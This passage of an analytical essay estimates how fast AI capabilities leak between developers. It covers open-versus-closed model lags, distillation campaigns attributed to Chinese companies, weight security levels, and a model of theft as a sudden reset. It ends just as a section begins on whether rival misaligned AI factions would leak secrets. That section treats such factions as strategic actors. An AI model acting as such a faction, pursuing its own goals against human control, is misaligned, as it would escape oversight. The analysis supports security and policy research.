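| Mansfield | Time until rivals know of a decision to develop | 12–18 months | None, because plans are not methods |
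| NBER | Most common citation lag between firms | 3.3 years for science, 4.8 for technology | None, because the lag includes new research and publication |
| Glitz and Meyersson | Effect of spying on industrial productivity | 1.3–2.4% of the gap a year | 0.1–0.2% of the gap |
| Soviet bomb | Time from the American test to the Soviet one | 4 years, perhaps 6 without spying | None, because it is a single case |
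| Comin and Hobijn | Time from invention to adoption by a country | 45 years | None, because secrecy plays little part |
| Comin and colleagues | Convergence in how much countries use a technology | 4% a year | 0.3% of the gap, including purchases and growth |

Software differs from these cases in several ways that affect how fast it leaks, including how much physical plant a rival must build before it can use a secret. The Soviet Union had a bomb design years before it had the plutonium, and East Germany could not make a modern chip without a modern factory. An AI developer that obtains a rival's training method can often try it the same day on chips it already owns. The delays in the lower half of the table are therefore probably longer than those between AI developers with similar computing power. A developer with far fewer chips would be in a position more like the Soviet Union's in 1945.

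Much industrial know-how is also tacit skill, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. But source code contains many of the details an engineer would otherwise have to learn from a colleague, and a copy works exactly like the original. Adapting the code or fixing a failed training run still takes some skill, unless AI systems can supply it.

The third difference is that engineers at American companies could move to a rival and bring tacit skill that a stolen document cannot convey. They could also discuss a problem with a competitor's staff, whereas Soviet and East German engineers had to rely mostly on documents and samples from spies. AI companies in the same city resemble Mansfield's firms in this respect, so a delay of about a year is a better starting point for them than East Germany's experience. Leaks between AI companies in hostile countries might be slower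 because fewer employees can move between them, although a spy who can copy code does not have to sketch a design from memory.

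## How fast do capabilities pass between AI developers today?

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the models. Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep the weights private and let customers use the models only over the internet. Most measurements of the gap between AI developers compare these two groups. On most benchmarks, the best open-weight models of 2026 trail the best closed ones by three to seven months, but this lag doesn't measure how much knowledge is leaking.

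### Open-weight and closed models

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when a closed model first scored as high as a given open-weight model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) does this with the Intelligence Index, a combination of difficult tests from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes a similar comparison using another Artificial Analysis index. On 3 December 2026, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind.

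The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months, averaged over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI re-estimated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these estimates. When it instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

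The six-month figure is closer to the calendar lag defined earlier. Epoch AI also found an average gap of 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The lag also depends on what the benchmark tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for hacking skills and for reasoning about furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that a British government institute gave a similar range for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that the lag is about twice as long on private tests, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI thought a plausible reason was that open-weight developers work harder at raising their scores on public tests.

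Two other estimates are relevant to whether the lag is changing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* compares the Intelligence Index with a wider set of 18 benchmarks.

| Source | Benchmark | Date of estimate | Lag in months | Change over time |
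|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI | January–May 2026 | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) | Up from an average of 3 in 2023–2025 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Intelligence Index | June 2026 | 3.4 | Shrinking, according to Dborin |
| Raschka | Another Artificial Analysis index | December 2026 | 3.1 | |
| Dborin | 18 benchmarks | 2026 | Just under 5 | Flat |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 | Shrinking |
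| Semafor | Hacking | August 2026 | 4–7 | Shrinking |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 | |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 | |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public tests | | 4–6 | Smallest in January 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private tests | | 8–10 | Smallest in January 2025 |

The lag was similar in 2024. In December of that year, about seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched it on four tests, according to SemiAnalysis. Since then the lag has grown on some benchmarks and shrunk on others, with no clear overall trend. Dborin's title gave 3 December 2026 as the date for an open-weight model at the frontier, but Raschka still found a three-month lag on that day.

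### China, the United States and the leading American companies

The lag between open-weight and closed models is also roughly the lag between China and the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* described Mozilla's figure as China's lag behind the United States. China's closed models were no further ahead than its open-weight models in spring 2026. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored 150.2 on the ECI, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on the same day, scored 151.6.

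The ECI scores allow a rough comparison of individual models:

| Chinese model | Released | Score | Earlier American model with a higher score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.8 | o3 (147.3), April 2025 | 3.3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 (147.3), April 2025 | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (150.0), August 2025 | 5.7 months |
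| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), November 2025 | 5.0 months |

These lags are noisy, since each score could be off by 3 points or more. They are also measured on release days, when each developer's lag is smallest. The lag then grows by a day every day until the developer's next release. Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind when it came out and 8.4 months behind on the day before Moonshot replaced it.

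American companies are closer to one another. Google took the highest ECI score from OpenAI in November 2025, lost it in December, took it back in February 2026 and lost it again in March. Some of these changes were much smaller than the margin of error. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was 1.8 months behind the first model with a higher score, and Meta's Muse Spark was 2.0 months behind. Anthropic's lag was 3.6 months in November 2025, but only because Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.1 points below GPT-5, so the lag may not really have shrunk.

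American companies don't always have short lags. Raschka put Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon can hire from the leading American companies more easily than Moonshot can, so if leaks through staff were the main influence on the lag, we would expect Ergo to have the shorter one.

### Why a lag is not a leakage rate

A follower that stays five months behind could be copying nearly everything, or it could be just as good at research as the leader and have started five months later. If both advance at constant speeds, the formula for Gan's resting gap gives

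leakage rate = (1 − follower's own research ÷ leader's speed) / lag.

For a steady lag of five months, the possible leakage rates range from zero to 20% a month:

| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's speed | Leakage rate that keeps the lag at 5 months |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% a month |
| 50% | 10% a month |
| 90% | 2% a month |
| 100% | 0% |

The follower's scores look the same in all four cases, so a lag measurement can't confirm Gan's assumption that 81% of the follower's progress comes from leakage. That figure is near the top of the table.

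A change in the lag is just as ambiguous. The lag could shrink because the follower bought more chips, or grow because the leader found an advantage that doesn't leak. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that closed developers could pull ahead in one area by training models directly on feedback from users. A rival could know how to do this and still lack the users to provide the feedback. Training on user feedback resembles the learning from deployment in Sytsma's model.

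One way to separate leakage from rivals' own research is to compare how long they take to match published and secret methods. If rivals matched a method within three months when the leader published it, but needed a year when the leader kept it secret, the difference would show how much publication helps. If they took equally long in both cases, they would probably be rediscovering the methods themselves. A single case isn't enough to tell. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, without publishing its training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival, R1, four months later. DeepSeek may have learned from o1, or it may already have been working on the same idea. R1 could provide a better test because DeepSeek published its method. Researchers could compare how much other developers improved over the next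 few months, depending on whether they already had a similar method.

Data on computing power would also help, because a follower that copies can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. Epoch AI estimated that Moonshot used about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, roughly an eleventh of its more speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5's release. Leakage could explain this, but so could efficient research by Moonshot or the general decline over time in the computing power needed to reach a given score. The estimates also leave out the computing power each company used for experiments, where copying would probably save the most.

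Comparing models that used the same computing power at the same time is more informative. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that scored 140.8. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released 11 days earlier and trained with almost the same compute, scored 145.8. So this comparison gives little sign that Alibaba was worse at research. But OpenAI had good reason to leave its best methods out of a model that anyone could study, and the two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap.

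The strongest evidence that a follower did its own research would be results it reached without access to the leader's work. While a leader keeps a model to itself, rivals can't distill it, which means training on its outputs. If they progress as fast during these periods as after a release, distillation probably contributes little. This test covers only distillation, since rivals might still learn about the leader's methods from former employees or spies.

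### Leads that nobody outside can see

Lags between released models tend to understate the leader's advantage. Epoch AI noted that closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons, and a model without enough public test results gets no ECI score.

A delay before release has the same effect. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, which Epoch AI treats as its publication date, but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. Qwen3-235B was 3.3 months behind o3's release and 7.1 months behind its announcement. The true lag may be in between, since OpenAI could have improved o3 before releasing it, and Alibaba had its own model for some time before releasing it in July.

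The measured lag is too short by the difference between the two developers' delays. If the leader holds its models back for five months and the follower for one, a measured lag of four months means a true lag of eight. This error matters less for trends if the delays stay the same. But if the leader gradually extends its delay from one month to five, its true lead grows by four months while the measured lag doesn't change.

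A developer can also use a hidden model in its own research before rivals have seen it. For several months, the leader then benefits from the feedback described earlier, while followers can neither use the model for research nor copy it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study its internal research. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the study for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results.

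METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI to estimate that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but said it had no decisive evidence for this.

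Part of the acceleration is visible only in models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued that a single jump followed by progress at the old speed could explain the public models alone, but not the public and internal models together. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted the data well with a jump followed by progress at 1.6 times the old speed.

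The few internal scores that METR could publish don't suggest a long hidden lead. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. By dprkay's calculation, this is about three weeks of progress at the recent trend of 29 points a year. However, dprkay took the two to be other versions of the same public models, so the comparison is a poor measure of how far ahead Anthropic's best internal model was.

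Some of Anthropic's acceleration may also have come from catching up with OpenAI and Google, rather than from AI speeding up research. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* points out that Anthropic used to trail on the ECI, and METR said that Anthropic's slow earlier growth could have inflated METR's estimate.

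Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of what might slow research down. METR could describe only the kind of evidence it had seen. In one published quotation, an Anthropic researcher's favoured explanation for the acceleration appears only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

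This is deliberate hoarding, and it suggests that Anthropic expected rivals to benefit from a written summary of its research, even without code or weights. It doesn't show how much they would have gained, because Anthropic can't know exactly what they have already discovered. Outsiders also can't check whether the redactions had other motives. The secrecy makes leakage harder to measure, because estimates of algorithmic progress could help separate what a developer discovers itself from what it learns from others.

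Even before METR's report, Anthropic disclosed less in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. Its public risk report in August 2026 said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of that research. The private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. A rival or regulator relying on the public report would have underestimated how fast Anthropic was progressing.

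Rivals still learned from the report that a leading developer was getting large gains from using AI in research and, according to Mowshowitz's summary, that METR had observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Learning only that an approach works is a borderline case of leakage.

### Is progress speeding up faster than the lag is shrinking?

The proportional gap grows if, each month, the pace of progress rises by a larger percentage than the calendar lag falls. Checking whether this is happening does not require knowing the leakage rate.

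Differences in ECI points behave roughly like proportional gaps, because when the index rises steadily, the length of tasks that models can complete grows exponentially. METR compared two periods whose midpoints are about 16 months apart. If the pace of progress rose smoothly between them, Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration works out to an increase of 4.0% a month. The 1.4-fold acceleration for all developers is 2.1% a month, and METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 gives 0.6% to 6.7%.

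Estimates of how the lag is changing differ even more. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months to four, or about 1.3% a month between the midpoints of its two periods. Dborin found no change across 18 benchmarks. Mozilla estimated that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, a 4.4-month lag shrinks by 0.41 months each month, or 9.3%.

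The table combines these estimates to show how fast the proportional gap would change each month:

| Change in the lag | Pace rises 0.6% a month | 2.1% | 4.0% | 6.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1.3% a month (Epoch AI) | +1.9% | +3.4% | +5.3% | +8.0% |
| Stays the same (Dborin) | +0.6% | +2.1% | +4.0% | +6.7% |
| Shrinks by 9.3% a month (Mozilla) | −8.7% | −7.2% | −5.3% | −2.6% |

The lead of closed models is therefore growing if Epoch AI or Dborin is right about the lag, and shrinking if Mozilla is right. The 2.1% column is the most relevant to their lead as a group because it uses models from all developers.

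If Mozilla's trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. Leakage alone can't put open-weight models ahead, so either their developers are now better at research or the trends won't last. The gap in points has moved in both directions. Epoch AI reported an average gap of 7 points in October 2025 and 8 in early 2026, while Mozilla found a gap of 5 on 1 September 2026. A gap measured on a single day can look unusually small if an open-weight model has just been released, and none of these figures includes unreleased models.

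Between American companies of similar research ability, a lead shrinks if the leakage rate itself exceeds acceleration. At an acceleration of 4.0% a month, that happens if the average secret lasts less than about 25 months, and at 6.7%, less than 15 months. If AI companies' secrets last only about a year, as in Mansfield's survey, leakage currently outweighs acceleration across METR's whole range. If knowledge took effect as slowly as it did through East German spying, at 0.1% to 0.2% a month, acceleration would outweigh leakage across that range.

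The acceleration could also stop or get much stronger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to double overall progress. Experiments still need computing power. New improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace. But she expected better AI to keep speeding up researchers, in which case the acceleration could compound. To outweigh leakage at the speed Mansfield found, the pace would have to double about every eight months, whereas at 4.0% growth a month it doubles every 17 months.

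## What does a rival gain from stolen weights, copied outputs or leaked methods?

A follower can learn from the leader in several ways, which the calculations so far treated as a single flow, and some help it for longer than others. A stolen model is useful immediately but goes out of date. A stolen training method is useless until the follower trains a model with it, but it can improve every model the follower trains afterwards.

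Suppose the leader is four times as capable as the follower. The leader doubles its capability every six months, and the follower's own research doubles the follower's capability every nine months. If the follower steals the leader's weights, it catches up at once. But its research is no faster than before, so after three years the leader is again four times as capable. If the follower instead steals the methods that make the leader's research faster, it also doubles its capability every six months, and the leader stays four times as capable. After three years the follower is equally far behind in either case, and from then on it is closer to the leader if it stole the methods.

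That result depends on the leaked methods staying useful. If they go out of date after one year, they keep the gap from growing by a further factor of 1.6, whereas the stolen weights closed a fourfold gap.

| What the follower obtains | Effect on its progress | Computing power it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One large jump, and faster research until the model goes out of date | Enough to run the model |
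| Outputs of the leader's model | A smaller jump each time the leader releases a better model | Enough to train its own model |
| Training methods and code | Faster progress until the methods go out of date | Enough for training runs and some experiments |
| Proof that something works | One saving of time | Enough to find a method and then train a model |
| Staff | Faster progress for as long as their skills are scarce | The same as for methods |
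| Chips | Faster progress until the chips are obsolete | Less, because the chips supply it |

Chips aren't knowledge, so smuggling them doesn't count as leakage. But they limit how much a follower can do with anything that leaks.

### Stolen weights

Weights are the product of all the data, research and computing power that went into a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and puts the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). At that rate, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for $78 million. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

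Running a stolen model at large scale is still expensive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run about a tenth as many copies of the model, so it would get much less research out of them.

Stolen weights also provide only part of what a rival needs to build the next model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) noted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind a model. It would not reveal which experiments had failed, or provide the practice tasks that the leader used in training.

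In *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published as a story in April 2025, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American company's best model in February 2027. China gains a powerful model but not the lead, because the American company has more chips and soon trains a better model. The story shows how a theft could close a gap only briefly, but it is not evidence that such a theft is likely.

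### Methods, demonstrations and staff

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered some methods more valuable than any single model, because a thief can apply them to several generations of their own models. Their example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would not have gained a model, but they could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more useful.

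By one estimate, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a follower whose methods are two years out of date needs about eight times as much computing power as the leader to get the same result.

Important methods can also be short enough to explain in a conversation. The 20 experts that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that leaks through people were highly feasible for every type of adversary. Employees might accidentally reveal something in a conference talk or at a party. A model's weights take up terabytes, so nobody can give them away like that.

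A follower still needs chips, data and engineers to use a method. Even if it understood a new method on the day of release, it might need three months for a training run, while the leader kept advancing. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI used much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If the two companies could copy the leader's methods completely, they would need far fewer experiments. Some of the experiments might be needed to make copied methods work, but the amount of computing power used suggests that leaked methods don't replace most of the companies' own research.

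Sometimes a follower makes rapid progress after learning little more than that something is possible. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of the public debut of DeepMind's similar system, AlphaFold 2, knowing only the broad outline of its design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI also heard that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. This is hearsay, and OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before the announcement. If the story is true, a developer with similar skills and chips needed very little information to catch up.

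Staff who change companies bring methods and practical skill with them, but they also move from followers to leaders. Epoch AI notes that the richest companies can pay the most and often hire researchers away from smaller ones. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The leader may therefore gain as much from the movement of staff as it loses.

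### The accusations against six Chinese companies

Distillation is the route with the most public evidence. In September 2026, the American intelligence agency NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They allegedly broke the American companies' terms of use and used intermediaries that hid their identities. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) pointed out that this is a weaker claim than saying the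 government directed it.

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI, and said it made their development timelines "significantly shorter". They argued that the campaigns were too large and sophisticated for distillation to be a mere supplement. But the size of a campaign is evidence of how much a company wanted the outputs, not of how much they improved its models.

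They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noted that DeepSeek had said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 from December 2025, but then their dates are wrong. They also accused Moonshot of distilling gpt-oss-20b, even though that model is open-weight. These problems don't undermine the general accusation, but they make the advisory an unreliable source on which data went into which model.

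The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that the allegations had no factual or legal basis. It defended distillation as a common practice, said that American companies distilled Chinese models extensively, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In another statement, the ministry credited the companies' success to many years of basic research.

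Leakage through distillation runs in both directions between American and Chinese companies, although a leader has less to learn from a weaker model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how the American company Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. Thinking Machines could do this legally because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights.

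### How large were the campaigns?

In October 2026, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, collected more detailed figures for Anthropic's models in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese companies. It attributed 28.8 million of them to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Alibaba's took place over about six weeks in spring 2026, or roughly 640,000 a day.

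A leader that sells access to its best model can't expect much delay before rivals start distilling it. Within a day of Anthropic releasing a new version of Claude, MiniMax had reportedly redirected almost half of its traffic to the new model.

However, China did most of its catching up before most of the known distillation took place, and the American lead then grew while distillation expanded. SCSP found that the best American models' lead over the best Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 9 by November 2025. The advisory dates DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024, Moonshot's from mid-2025, and those of Alibaba and MiniMax from late 2025. Chinese companies might have distilled American models earlier undetected, and the lead might have grown more without the later campaigns. SCSP accepted that benchmark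 scores can't distinguish distillation gains from China's own progress.

### How much does distillation contribute?

Developers usually train a language model first on a huge amount of text, then on examples of good answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Distillation helps most with the second stage, because a stronger model can write the examples.

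Several AI researchers think copied outputs matter less than they used to, because more of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, where a model has to learn from its own attempts and another model's outputs can't replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled examples mostly give a model a good starting point. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 without such examples, though less efficiently. The harder problems are designing varied practice tasks and grading the attempts reliably, and each developer has to solve these itself. The essay also suggests that Chinese companies could pay human experts for examples, as American companies do, in which case distillation mainly saves them money. Zyphra distills other companies' models too, so its researchers know the technique well but have an interest in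 defending it.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* similarly concludes that distillation was useful but not crucial, based on the first exchange counts that Anthropic published, in early 2026. It estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. That is enough for a real improvement, since Olmo 3, an openly documented American model, used a set of about 20 billion tokens of examples. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. The article also argues that a distilled model can overtake its teacher. Claude Sonnet was at one time better than the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

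The clearest disagreement with the agencies concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3, which they said was trained using a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Before they published the advisory, Nathan Lambert, who also writes Interconnects, had argued in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected Kimi K3. The agencies may have had evidence that he lacked. But Moonshot could also have collected data from Fable 5 without gaining much from it. Lambert noted that researchers often find that the strongest model is not the best teacher, and that a distilled set of examples is only the start of a long process. He expected distillation to help most when a developer enters a new field, such as advanced physics, where its own model can't yet produce good examples.

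Experiments confirm that distillation transfers some abilities much better than others. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples from R1. Epoch AI compared their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Size (parameters in use) | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled model | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
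| Distilled model | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled model | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score on competition problems but less than half on science questions, where random guessing gives 25%. A follower that distills a leading model may therefore look closer to the leader on some benchmarks than it really is.

Epoch AI tentatively guessed that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. The time this saves can be roughly estimated from the pace of AI progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cited estimates that the computing power used in leading training runs grew about fivefold a year, while better algorithms made that computing power about three times as effective each year, for a combined 15-fold annual increase. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing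 power and equally good methods would be about 10 months behind. If distillation cut the computing power it needs by a factor of three, it would be about 5 months behind. A factor of two would save about 3 months, and a factor of five about 7.

Five months is well within the range of lags measured on benchmarks, so distillation could plausibly account for about half of what keeps Chinese developers close. But the estimate assumes that distillation helps all abilities equally, which the R1 scores contradict, and the growth rates are partly from before 2024.

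The saving also lasts only as long as the follower can use the leader's newest models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But the Zyphra researcher thought Chinese progress would barely slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) asked what would happen to the gap if the United States slowed down. They separated the abilities China gets from its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States, through routes including distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning staff. They thought distillation deserved particular attention because it plausibly contributes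 a lot and is relatively easy to reduce.

### How well do developers guard their weights?

The public record of stolen or leaked models is short. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. In both cases the weights appeared online, so every follower could benefit at once. The best-known prosecution concerns trade secrets. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, Axios reported.

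This record probably leaves out a lot. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most sophisticated intruders also stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. The lack of a known theft by a foreign government is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

In 2024, RAND interviewed 32 experts and described five levels of security for weights. Level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and level 2 can probably stop most professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. Level 4 should stop most operations by leading state-backed groups, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND warned that if AI improved quickly, developers would need to invest far more in security than they seemed likely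 to.

Developers' progress since then is hard to judge, because they can't safely publish everything about their defences. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues created a similar five-level scale for methods. They thought most leading developers might already be taking the measures its lower levels require. Since protecting methods at a given level also requires protecting the weights, this suggests that most of them have at least basic security for both. A determined intelligence service could probably still get past it. The highest levels could take years to reach and might require a government's help.

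### Theft as a sudden reset

A constant leakage rate describes distillation and staff moves fairly well, because both leak a little knowledge all the time. It doesn't fit the theft of weights, which can close most of the gap in a day after years without a leak. In a better model of theft, the gap grows without leakage until a theft suddenly shrinks it.

Suppose that each theft brings the follower level with the leader, and assume that the stolen model works for the thief as well as it did for its owner. Afterwards, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows at a constant rate r. Thefts happen at random, on average p times a year. The ratio exceeds K only if there has been no theft for long enough, and the chance of this at any given moment is

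K^(−p/r).

If the ratio doubles every six months, r is about 1.39 a year. The ratio then takes about 20 months to grow tenfold, so the leader is at least ten times as capable only if the last theft was more than 20 months ago. With an average of one theft a year, the chance of that is 10^(−0.72), or 19%.

| Thefts per year | Median ratio | Share of time with at least a tenfold gap | Average wait for the first tenfold gap |
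|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 19% | 4 years |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.6% | 13 years |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.1% | 190 years |

Going from one theft a year to two cuts the share of time with a tenfold gap by a factor of five. But no rate of theft rules out such a gap forever, because eventually a long enough period will pass without a theft. If a tenfold gap were enough for a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would need to reach it only once, so the last column would matter more than the share of time.

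The model assumes the leader has a lasting advantage, such as more chips or better methods. Without one, a follower that caught up would stay level with the leader.

It also assumes that a stolen model is up to date and works immediately. If the follower needs six months to put it to use, the leader's model will be twice as capable as the stolen one by then. With that delay, a tenfold gap would exist 31% of the time instead of 19% if there is one theft a year, and 1% of the time if there are four. Thefts may also come in clusters, for instance if a spy steals several models before the leader discovers the breach and improves its security. Clustering makes the periods without theft longer, so large gaps become more common even if the average number of thefts stays the same.

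Theft also becomes less effective as progress speeds up. If the gap doubled every month and a half instead of every six months, a rival would have to steal four times a year to be tenfold behind only 19% of the time.

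## Would misaligned AI factions leak more or less than human organisations?

Nobody has observed rival factions of misaligned AI, so there are only arguments, not measurements, about how fast their secrets would leak. Most of these arguments are based on how human secrets leak and what would change if AI systems did the research. Some apply to any AI that replaces human researchers, while others depend on the AI systems having goals of their own.

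The answer also depends on whether leakage is measured against calendar time or research progress. Suppose a faction's secrets leak ten times as fast as a company's do today, but its research runs 100 times as fast. The faction leaks more in calendar time, but it makes ten times as much progress as the company before a typical secret gets out, so its rivals would find it harder to keep up.

### No staff to hire or bribe

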